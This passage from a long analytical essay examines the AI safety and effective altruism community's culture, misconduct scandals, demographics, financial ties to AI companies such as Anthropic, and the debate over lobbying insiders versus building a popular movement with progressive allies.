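LessWrong's 2023 census suggests that the typical reader lives more quietly than the people Greenwood describes. In the census, 73% said that meeting other members in person wasn't part of their everyday life, 17% preferred polyamory (having several partners with everyone's consent), and 84% had never been in a relationship with anyone they met through the community. But the census reached readers all over the world, while the people Greenwood describes live near the AI companies and would probably answer differently. They also have far more influence over AI policy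 than readers who live far away.

When people's housing, work and relationships overlap, harm can result even if nobody intends it. If a woman's housemate works for her employer and her former partner advises the foundation that pays them both, she could lose her home and career by complaining about one of the men. In early 2023, two magazine reports described women in roughly that position.

### The misconduct reports of 2023

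For her February TIME report, *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, Charlotte Alter spoke to more than 30 people connected with effective altruism. Seven women described sexual misconduct, from harassment and coercion to assault. Some said the mixing of work and private life had left them vulnerable, and that men had pressed them to try polyamory. One woman said an influential man had made sexual remarks to her while she was staying at his home for a job interview.

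Later that month the man identified himself on the Effective Altruism Forum, apologised, and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity hired outside lawyers to investigate. A member of the Centre's community health team, which handles complaints, had known about the man's behaviour since 2021 and apologised for her handling of it. The Centre said it had already barred some of the other accused men from its events. The man admitted the central facts of his case, but no published inquiry has tested most of the other cases.

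In March, Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* that harassment and abuse were distressingly common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. She relied on interviews with eight women at different levels of the community. Most of the evidence was again testimony, but in 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops in Berkeley, had acknowledged mishandling complaints about a man in its circle, whom it then banned.

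Some effective altruists responded by asking whether the number of cases was high for a movement of several thousand people. This is a fair statistical question, but nobody has the figures to answer it, since neither magazine set out to measure a rate and few organisations of any kind publish one. As a first response to women describing assaults, it also sounded to many people like an excuse, much as Nerst's account of decoupling would predict. A women's organisation deciding whether to join a coalition with AI safety groups has the more practical concern of what would happen if one of its own members made a complaint. The answer in 2023 was not reassuring, because a complaint had led to a resignation only after about two years and a magazine article.

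### Manifest 2024

The next public quarrel was over the guest list of Manifest, a forecasting conference organised by people from the prediction-market company Manifold. It took place in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue whose owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong. Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that several guests had promoted eugenics or racial theories of intelligence. The guests included Richard Hanania, who had written for white-supremacist websites under a false name and has since disowned those articles, and Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who had published a paper called *Defending Eugenics*.

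Nobody disputed that these people had come. Lightcone disputed other details in the Guardian's article, much of which was about money from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, defended the invitations in an Effective Altruism Forum reply titled *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* He said the organisers had picked guests because they were interesting, not for their opinions about race.

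The guests' views were not necessarily shared by everyone who attended, and a forecasting conference does not represent AI safety as a whole. Some of the strongest objections came from effective altruists, who complained on the forum that the event made the whole movement look tolerant of racism. But Chen's defence does not address how a guest list affects people who are not on it. A Black researcher who learns that several guests think she is innately less intelligent may decide not to attend, and the organisers would never find out how many people had considered coming but stayed away. People who had read Bostrom's email the year before had further reason to think that this was a pattern.

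### Who is missing, and where they drop out

Transformer's reporter described the crowd at the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026 as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This is one person's impression of a small crowd, but it matches the surveys. AI-generated coverage of the protest showed roughly what a left-wing organiser would have hoped for, with a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman with a megaphone and a banner about saving jobs.

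The article also lists people whom AI is already hurting and the movement hardly includes: first-generation college graduates struggling in the job market, women humiliated by fake pornography, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, asked how people who had never heard from someone like him could design a solution that would benefit him.

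None of this explains why people are absent. A 2025 poll by Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so a lack of worry doesn't explain why women are scarce. Transformer suggests that some stay away because the field gives low priority to the harms they worry about. That is plausible, but the field would also have few women if they never heard of it, were turned down when they applied, or left because of how men treated them. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

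Better evidence on rejection comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with AI safety mentors. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the results of four rounds of applications, the latest for summer 2026. Across the four rounds, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met the mentors' standard. So there are fewer women among successful applicants mainly because fewer women apply. Women's share of applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% in the earliest round to 31% in the latest.

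Given the sample size, women's true success rate could still be about two percentage points below men's, or slightly above it. Even equal rates would not show equal treatment if only unusually well-qualified women applied. MATS had to estimate who had met the standard in the two earlier rounds, and it had too little data to say much about race.

Beliefs about who belongs may put women off before they apply. AE Studio found that male and female alignment researchers differed on whether the work requires an engineering background. Effective altruists in the same study overestimated how highly their community valued intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. If members overestimate how much intelligence counts, newcomers probably do too, and some capable people will decide they are not clever enough to apply.

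In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10 on average, while everyone else averaged 6.88. Men were also slightly more likely to expect to be involved three years later. White and non-white members were about equally satisfied. The gender differences are small, but they suggest that women have a somewhat worse time inside the movement. The survey cannot show how many women the movement has driven out, because anyone unhappy enough to leave had already gone.

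### Three researchers' account of alienation

Surveys rarely capture what makes someone feel unwelcome. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) tried to identify it from their own experience as graduate students in AI at private American universities. They recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months, looked for common themes, and wrote up three episodes. They describe computer science in general, not the AI safety community, but that community recruits heavily from the same departments.

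The first episode took place in an introductory data science course. For one assignment, students had to predict insurance risk from medical records, starting by deleting patients whose data were far from the norm. The three realised that this rule would delete people like them. The assignment included a discussion question about who was being removed and how the model might then fail them. The students then had to delete the records anyway, because the program that graded their work accepted nothing else. Raman and colleagues concluded that the course had taught them to mention an ethical problem and carry on.

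Later, as new graduate students, they learned how research on computer vision had contributed to surveillance and military systems. They asked senior colleagues whether some of these tools should exist at all. The colleagues were kind, and advised them to build "ethical" versions. Some also warned them not to become the "ethics person" in their field, because others would take their technical skills less seriously. The students still came away feeling that they were not allowed to ask the question.

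They argue that computer scientists have turned a technical habit into a social one. Programmers rely on abstraction, which means leaving out details that don't matter for the task. They say researchers do the same to people when they discount a colleague's experience as irrelevant or distance themselves emotionally from the harm their work may cause. They don't want to abolish abstraction, but they object when it removes something the purpose requires, such as the sick people an insurance model is supposed to cover.

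As a remedy, Raman and colleagues propose that researchers pay attention to unease as evidence that something harmful may be going on. Many rationalists would find this hard to accept, because they train themselves to be wary of strong feelings, which can make a bad argument seem good. Both habits are useful. The students' discomfort did point to a real flaw in the assignment, because a model trained without the records of unusual patients will probably serve those patients badly. But the students could not have learned from their discomfort how badly, or whether keeping those records would have made the predictions worse for everyone else.

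In the third episode, the three researchers finally felt at ease. They attended a reading group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where people spoke slowly, explained the terms of their own disciplines and welcomed criticism of basic assumptions. An effective altruist might have felt accused at the same meeting, because the group was discussing Gebru and Torres's paper, which argues that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics.

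An account by three people who chose to write about alienation cannot show how common it is. All three also stayed in AI research, so their account better explains why people feel uncomfortable than why they leave. It does show how people can feel excluded without meeting a hostile colleague, which a count of complaints would miss.

### Wariness of activist spaces

AI safety people have their own reasons for avoiding progressive groups. They fear being publicly shamed for a clumsy remark, having to state their views on capitalism or policing before anyone will discuss AI, and being excluded if the group finds those views unacceptable.

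Some of these fears come from real events. Disability activists disrupted an effective altruist meeting at the University of Victoria in Canada. In 2019 Google appointed an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after thousands of employees protested against including the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The employees objected to her record on transgender rights and immigration, and saw no reason to give her a say over AI. People who thought any council was better than none felt that a dispute over one member had destroyed the project.

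Effective altruists also restrict themselves to avoid such disputes. In 2020 the movement's Munich group cancelled an online talk by the economist Robin Hanson because members worried about being associated with his writing about sex and rape. Critics saw the decision as proof that the movement had begun to fear public anger, while defenders thought a small volunteer group could choose its own speakers. The same dispute arose again in 2024 over Manifest, whose organisers made the opposite choice.

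The fear of ideological tests has some basis too. One of the left's most common complaints about effective altruism is that it does not oppose capitalism, and some critics think a career in finance disqualifies a person, however much they donate. One member who promotes the movement in a school reported far more resistance from socialist pupils than from conservative ones. Someone who came to AI safety from a trading firm would probably be poorly received at a socialist meeting.

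Progressive leaders have described similar problems in their own organisations. In *Building Resilient Organizations* (2022), Maurice Mitchell, national director of the Working Families Party, warned against a "maximalism" that treats any compromise as betrayal, and against using personal identity to settle arguments about strategy. Because Mitchell was writing for the left and wanted to strengthen its organisations, his essay makes it hard to dismiss the safety community's fears as prejudice. However, he was describing how activists treat one another and had no evidence about how they treat visitors.

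Progressive groups also have reasons for some of the rules that visitors find frightening. A tenants' union might ask newcomers where they stand on evictions to find out whether they would side with a landlord in a dispute. An AI safety group similarly might ask whether an applicant takes the risk of human extinction seriously. Such a test becomes a barrier when it covers subjects unrelated to the joint work, for example when someone who wants to help write a rule on AI testing must first explain their views on Israel or open borders.

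People who expect to be publicly shamed at a meeting will probably stay away, and so will not discover whether their fear was justified. A safety researcher may worry about seeming callous at a union meeting for asking how many people a policy would help. The students in *Abstracted Away* similarly worried that colleagues would think them naive for asking whether a technology should exist.

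## Money and closeness to AI companies

Many progressives want to know whether AI safety people would side with an AI company in a dispute. Members of the safety community have founded AI companies, invested in them, worked for them and shared houses with their staff.

### How the ties formed

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that people worried about AI safety had started the best AI companies. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. OpenAI's founders presented their project as a way to stop AI from doing immense damage. Anthropic's founders promised an even more cautious company, and most of the $580 million they raised in one early round came from rationalists and effective altruists.

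Alexander compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace were equally welcome and went to the same parties. Daniel Filan later made the same point with a remark about oil companies founded by people worried about climate change. Both comparisons show how odd the arrangement looks from outside, but they leave out the AI company founders' reason for it, which has no equivalent in the oil industry. The founders expected somebody to build advanced AI anyway, and hoped that a careful company in the lead would have time to study the dangers.

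The movement's donors helped fund these companies. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and another large funder of the movement, as an early investor in Anthropic, along with Moskovitz and Tallinn.

Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, made about $840 million in grants in 2025, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. Justen's total of $530 million for AI risk since 2016 is hard to reconcile with this, so the two figures probably measure different things.

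Anthropic's founders could soon give far more. Based on the company's October share filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder held about 240 million shares, and that a public sale could double the shares' value. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, including 80% of their Anthropic shares, according to the forum post. At the October value, those pledged shares are worth about $78 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about sixteen times what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks in 2025.

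People move between funders and companies too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. At the foundation, he had led a team studying the beliefs behind its priorities. He intended to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lost value, but admitted that owning them might distort his incentives. A reader on LessWrong asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone in such a job might have to conclude that further training was unsafe, and would lose a lot of money by saying so.

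Dario Amodei now denies any link with effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that he is considered a key figure in its early days. The forum post quotes his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as saying that he was a fan of the charity evaluator GiveWell in about 2007. Admiring GiveWell doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and a company selling shares has reason to avoid a movement that critics call a cult. But the denial is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect Anthropic, since they can look up the company's early investors.

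### Anthropic's political giving

Anthropic's two largest known political gifts went to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and works with both parties. Anthropic announced them in February and July (Anthropic, 2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) used federal filings to trace what executives and staff gave.

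| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company |
| Dario Amodei | Public First, an allied super PAC | $1 million | Filings, via Mission Local |
| Five Anthropic employees | Public First | Up to $2.2 million | Filings, via Mission Local |
| A Google DeepMind engineer | Public First | $250,000 | Filings, via Mission Local |
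| An Anthropic researcher | Dream NYC, which backed the pro-regulation candidate Alex Bores | $790,000 | Filings, via Mission Local |
| An OpenAI research engineer | Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC | $200,000 each | Filings, via Fearn |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI laws | $25 million | Filings, via Fearn |

Anthropic says that Public First Action may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. But the gifts may still free up other money for elections. Suppose a group plans to spend $15 million on education and $5 million on candidates. If a company gives it another $5 million for education, the group can move $5 million of its other money from education to candidates, doubling its spending on candidates without breaking the company's condition.

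Nobody has shown that Public First Action did this, and outsiders would find it hard to check because the group does not have to name its donors. In July, Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, listed $20.8 million in election spending by the network's three super PACs but only $9.2 million raised. Late filings may account for some of the gap.

Citation Needed also describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, but Anthropic's share appears smaller in the group's own figures. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group reported having raised more than $80 million by 30 June. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, at most a quarter of the total. If nobody else gave in the next three weeks, the July gift raised Anthropic's share to about 40%. Some of the undisclosed donors may work at Anthropic.

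Left-leaning critics often don't distinguish this money from Brockman's. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, mentions Anthropic's condition on elections but treats both super PAC networks as parts of one industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts the two camps together, for a total of more than $180 million. The Center objects to a few rich companies and people deciding how governments regulate them. That objection applies to Anthropic even if every rule it wants is a good one.

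### The argument from dependence

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share the fear of superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which has also published a warning about utilitarians at AI companies by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The objection can be set out in three steps:

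1. A movement that depends on an industry cannot check it.
2. The AI safety movement depends on AI companies.
3. Therefore the AI safety movement cannot check AI companies.

Trade unions are a counterexample to the first premise. Their members depend on an industry for their wages, yet they strike against it. They can because the employer also needs them and because their dues fund the union. A union funded by the employer would be much weaker, which is partly why American law forbids employers to finance unions. Dependence therefore weakens a critic most when the company can withdraw something the critic needs without losing anything itself.

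The second premise is true of some parts of the movement. Non-profits that test unreleased models need the companies' permission, and researchers who hope to work at Anthropic have reason not to offend it. But PauseAI needs very little from the companies it protests against. Most of the movement's philanthropic money has so far come from a fortune made at Facebook, but the movement will depend more on AI wealth if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges and spend much of the money on safety.

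Jacobin adds that the companies benefit from the movement, arguing that research on interpretability and on training models with human feedback has improved their products without solving alignment. If so, charitable money has paid for some of the industry's product development. Jacobin's claim that safety can't be a neglected cause when Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion is weaker, because a valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn and is poor evidence of how much anyone spends on safety.

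### Co-optation

Co-optation happens when an organisation neutralises its critics by drawing them into its work, funding or social life. It does not require a plan or a bad motive.

Suppose an evaluator at a non-profit tests a company's models. If she breaches her duty by taking money to hide a bad result, that is corruption. If the results convince her that a model is safe, and would have convinced her without any ties to the company, that is honest persuasion. Co-optation is subtler. She reports every result accurately but, perhaps without ever noticing, stops asking whether the company should build the next model at all, because the question would annoy her friends and might end her access.

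Regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written or enforced to suit itself, differs from all of these because its target is the government. A safety advocate can support capture without having been co-opted. In 2022 Alexander said he would accept rules that let only three big companies research superintelligence, provided they had to go slowly. He disliked the idea as a "sort-of-libertarian" but thought it might be worth it. A progressive who campaigns against monopolies would oppose such rules no matter how independent their supporters were.

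Money can also co-opt a field without changing anyone's mind. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors with Anthropic wealth are likely to support groups whose work is compatible with the company's continued operation, such as those that test its models, and unlikely to give much to groups that want it to stop. Suppose ten groups have budgets of $1 million each, and five of them want the company to stop. If donors double the budgets of the other five every year for three years, those five will have $40 million between them. The critics' share of the field's money will have fallen from 50% to 11%, even if nobody's views have changed.

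This is a prediction, since most of the founders' money has yet to arrive. Coefficient Giving supports Transformer, which has published harsh criticism of the safety community, so a funder with ties to the field can pay for dissent. But a donor who holds shares in a company has more to lose from a campaign to shut it down than from criticism of a community's manners.

### What closeness has achieved

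Alexander thought the case for breaking with the companies was "pretty slim". He argued that the companies' safety teams did good work, with plenty of funding and access to the latest models, and that a campaign against the companies might end this. It could also make AI researchers see the safety community as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. And it would most damage the companies that cared enough to feel ashamed, letting others take the lead. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044.

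Four years later, the companies that safety people helped to start lead the field, and they are racing each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company will not slow down on its own, is relying on AI that improves itself, and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. The founders will keep control as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to help govern the company. Any company slightly more careful than its worst competitor can use Alexander's argument, so critics who accept it have no point at which to stop making allowances.

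Insiders have some influence. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October he told staff he had no plans to give the super PAC Leading the Future a second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages and credited the staff with his decision. Their position was much like that of a strong union because their talent is hard to replace, as the political scientist Zhao Li told Mission Local. But the super PAC had already received the first $25 million.

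Companies with safety-minded leaders have also supported rules for themselves. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed California's SB 53, which makes AI companies with revenue above $500 million publish their safety protocols. Companies trying to capture regulation often seek rules that burden smaller rivals, but this requirement exempts them. In July, Anthropic said governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI managers had publicly opposed an earlier California bill by Scott Wiener, but 17 employees gave a total of $93,000 to his campaign for Congress.

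According to the November edition of Gage's guide, safety and populist super PACs together spent $44.4 million in the 2026 elections, while the tech right spent $27.9 million. This is strong evidence that safety money sometimes opposes industry money. It is less persuasive to those who, like Sledge, count Anthropic's allies as part of the industry, because on that view much of the contest was between two groups of AI companies and their investors.

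The conclusion that the movement cannot check AI companies is therefore too strong. But most of these cases involve a rule that Anthropic supports or a political opponent it shares with the safety movement. The OpenAI employees came closest to making their own company's leadership act against its wishes, but they changed only one man's donations. These cases do not refute Williams's doubt that the movement can stop the industry.

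### Guardrails Alliance

The super PAC Guardrails Alliance complicates the charge that AI money makes a group unreliable. The Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Gage quotes its goal as making "AI money politically toxic". Yet Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer who was its largest donor in September, had provided 27% of the $741,778 it had received by the end of June.

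Guardrails claimed to have about $5 million available when it launched, presumably including pledges, and Cerón Uribe's gift would be only 4% of that. At least six other OpenAI employees have donated much smaller amounts. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste without rules that hold companies accountable.

A ban on money from the AI industry would have ruled out this gift. The organisers accepted it, so they seem to care more about a donor's aims than about the donor's employer. The gift paid for a campaign against a network backed by the president of the donor's own company. Cerón Uribe also gave as an individual, and the group would still have union money if technology workers left.

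Even a sincere donor can co-opt a group. AI researchers are often paid partly in shares, so a group that relied on their donations might attack Brockman's super PAC enthusiastically but say little about a special tax on AI profits. There is no sign that Guardrails has held back in this way. It would face a test if its union donors wanted such a tax and its OpenAI donors did not.

### Why friendliness looks like allegiance

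People who have organised against an employer learn to notice who gets on well with management. A manager who hears of a union drive may promote its leaders or invite them onto a committee, and a worker who has lunch with the boss may let slip when the strike will start. Organisers have seen similar tactics outside the workplace. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) describes gas companies that advertise their work with conservationists and meat producers that speak at length about animal welfare. Crary calls this reputation laundering and warns that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong. A company can use a friendly critic to improve its reputation, whatever the critic privately thinks.

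Friendliness with management is therefore useful evidence in a workplace, but may be much weaker evidence in San Francisco. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organiser thinks 30% of possible allies would side with the company in a dispute. In a factory, 90% of the people who would side with the company are friendly with management, compared with 30% of everyone else. Someone friendly with management then has a 56% chance of siding with the company, because 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21) = 0.56. In the AI safety community, where people live and go to parties with company staff, perhaps 80% of the loyal allies are friendly with them too. If the 90% figure stays the same, friendliness raises the chance only from 30% to 33%. An organiser who judges people in AI safety by the factory standard will distrust many of them without good reason.

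AI safety people make the opposite mistake if they assume everyone can see that being friends with someone doesn't mean approving of their work. Researchers are used to criticising a colleague's work and then having dinner with them. Alexander described the hostile option as perhaps to "glare a little" at a friend who takes a job making AI more powerful. A union organiser would find that a very mild response to somebody who might be helping to end the world.

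### Conflict of interest or culture

Suppose a safety group and a union agree on how dangerous AI is and want the same law on outside testing. If the group's director owns Anthropic shares and the company wants weak enforcement, the union has a good reason to worry about what she will accept in negotiations. She could address that worry by selling the shares, leaving the negotiations to a colleague, or publishing her group's funding and limiting how much comes from any one company, but not by having better manners. If she did all of that and the union still refused to work with her because she used to live with an Anthropic engineer, the remaining barrier would be mostly cultural.

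This barrier reflects a real conflict of interest much more than unfamiliar vocabulary or the charge of eugenics does. The conflict will probably grow as AI companies' employees and founders become rich enough to fund the groups that judge those companies. But it varies from person to person. A volunteer who came to a protest after reading about ChatGPT has no shares in these companies, and distrusting that volunteer because of Anthropic's investors is guilt by association.

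Before forming a coalition, a union could ask an AI safety group to publicly support one measure that the group's largest donors oppose. Doing so might cost the group money, so it would be better evidence of independence than a promise.

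## Persuading insiders or building popular power

Even without pressure from donors, an AI safety group might decline to back a union's measure in public because its staff may think that a public demand would make the officials who write the rules less willing to listen to them. Safety groups have mostly relied on private persuasion, while progressive organisers have mostly learned that officials act under public pressure. Organisers can see the safety group's silence as complicity, while the group can see organisers as careless about what they ask for.

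### How each method works

The inside game means persuading decision-makers directly to make a change. For example, an expert might meet a senator's aide, explain a danger the aide has had no time to study, and offer a draft clause. The aide gets useful help without political harm, and is willing to listen to the expert next time. This approach needs very few people, and it works best on subjects most voters ignore, because nobody punishes the senator for taking the advice.

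Leicht describes how the tech right gained influence through access in Trump's second administration. Software engineers bring Republicans almost no votes, because they are few and live in a state the party will not win. The tech right instead offered expertise and business contacts, and got its way on subjects such as cryptocurrency that few other people cared about. Leicht thinks its influence shrinks as AI becomes a question of jobs, children and electricity bills, because those issues draw in groups that have voters behind them. Safety experts who rely on access would lose influence for the same reason.

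The outside game means seeking change by organising public pressure on decision-makers. An organiser finds people who share a grievance and gives them a way to punish an official or a company for ignoring it, such as a vote, a strike or a boycott. The official has to believe that refusing will hurt them more than giving in, but doesn't have to agree with the group. How much force the threat has depends on the group's ability to carry it out. For example, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a group called Guardrails Action told politicians to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition".

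Outside campaigns often aim to end in a negotiation. According to Gage, AI populists use harms such as surveillance and job loss to recruit people for larger demands about wealth and power. Many of them hope that a halt to data centres will make room for a broader law, though some think it is the wrong issue to focus on. Others propose a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process, to bring the companies into negotiations, where someone will still need to know what to ask for.

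### Why the safety community chose persuasion

The early fear that publicity would start a race had some basis. Transformer points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the subject from obscure blogs to the best-seller list in 2014 and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy technologists, the sort of people whom advocates of an inside game try to persuade. The episode is a good reason to be careful about telling powerful people that a technology could rule the world, but it hardly applies to telling nurses and electricians, who cannot start an AI laboratory.

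The community also had faith in expertise. According to Transformer, the field assumed that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem with enough money and computing power, and without anyone else's permission. Akshyae Singh adds that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. That habit favours persuading insiders, because a lobbyist can count meetings and amended clauses, while a movement may have nothing to show for years before winning a great deal at once.

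### Why organisers trust numbers

Organisers who "center the most impacted" also look for people who can make a company lose money or an official lose votes by withholding their support. Customers, workers and voters can do this, but researchers usually can't, even with a good argument. In Transformer, Alex McCoy of Humans First argued that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone, and that it needs allies with power of their own.

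*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes a similar case directly to the safety community. It argues that AI safety is the same kind of fight against corporate power that labour and the populist left have always led. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, had earlier worked at the charity GiveDirectly, and now advises Guardrails Alliance. The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce AI companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when such a rule is close to passing. Laws against other harms, such as chatbots in schools, would also cost the companies money, so the people who want those laws face the same opponents.

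The claim about profits is strongest for a rule that applies to only one company. A company might accept lower profits if the rivals it fears had to slow down too, and Amodei's call for a slowdown is at least consistent with that. A law can also cut profits without preventing a catastrophe. Keeping chatbots out of schools might protect children and lose the companies some customers, but the companies could still train more dangerous models. The two groups still have a reason to campaign together against a common opponent, provided nobody expects one group's law to achieve the other's goals.

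In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Jeff Hauser (2026) of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises presidential power, argues that the safety community's caution is inconsistent with its own beliefs. People who truly expect AI to endanger humanity, he says, should accept policies that fall short of their ideal, because nobody demands precision in a real emergency. Doctors give chemotherapy although it destroys hair and muscle, and firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire.

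The comparison to chemotherapy is a good answer to someone who rejects a data-centre moratorium merely for being crude. But doctors use chemotherapy because trials have shown it works. If a county's moratorium only moves the data centre to the next county, the emergency is a reason to look for a better policy.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht urged the safety community not to mobilize the public, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. His first objection is that useful rules depend on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies spend on training a model compared with running it. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a legal threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, would now be asking for something unworkable. A few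 experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but a movement's members may see the change as a betrayal.

Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people are dying, but a movement against extinction risk has no agreed way to tell when its demands should change, because that risk can't be observed falling. Leicht also doubts that technical arguments about loss of control will attract many supporters. The organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology firms, and these people could soon take over the movement. Politicians would then satisfy them with laws that meet a general demand for regulation but do little about catastrophe.

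His other objections concern credibility. In July 2025, 99 senators voted against the moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. It included prominent figures on the right, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign posing as a popular one. The credibility of expert groups would suffer too. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as separate, which is hard to achieve when they share donors.

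Leicht would rather have narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by campaigning for laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign in the same way on copyright, and unions on work.

Leicht's own example of a successful movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, complicates his argument about changing demands. He notes that the campaign united people with very different motives and could not easily have moved them to another subject. But it won what it asked for, and PauseAI's demand is nearly as simple. His warning about astroturf has held up better. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement that the effective altruist left had built to infiltrate the right. The article is a partisan attack, and its description of the group as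 a "censorship vehicle" is not evidence of anything, but it used the group's ties to effective altruism just as Leicht had feared.

### McCoy's reply

McCoy called Leicht's view "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found in the AI safety community. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies have organised by then will shape the law. He expects hundreds of people to turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms and says the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaires and executives. He thinks people who fear extinction have been fighting the same disease from another angle.

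Leicht compares a popular movement with the situation in 2025, when safety experts had credibility and vague public sympathy. McCoy compares it with a future in which other people have built the movement without those experts. By autumn 2026 McCoy's comparison was the more realistic one, since unions, data-centre campaigners and populist politicians had already organised, leaving the safety community to decide whether to join them. Leicht's concern that existential risk would be overlooked in a movement with such allies applies just as much to joining one as to building one. He told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

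John Sherman's career supports both of them. Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He now runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to the general public, and he wants safety advocates to take "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. Few people in AI safety have his skill at talking to outsiders. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words.

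On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. For Leicht's side, such an association could damage every group with "AI safety" in its name. Transformer argued instead that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence, and pointed out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect.

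### The left's own inside game

Progressives do not always take their case to the public either. Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups that has been lobbying for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy says this work has gone fairly well but the left has failed to turn it into a political message ordinary people would recognise. Public campaigns are expensive, and Bracy says the left has less money for them than conservatives or AI safety organisations. Bracy also thinks AI safety organisations reserve their sharpest criticism for progressives.

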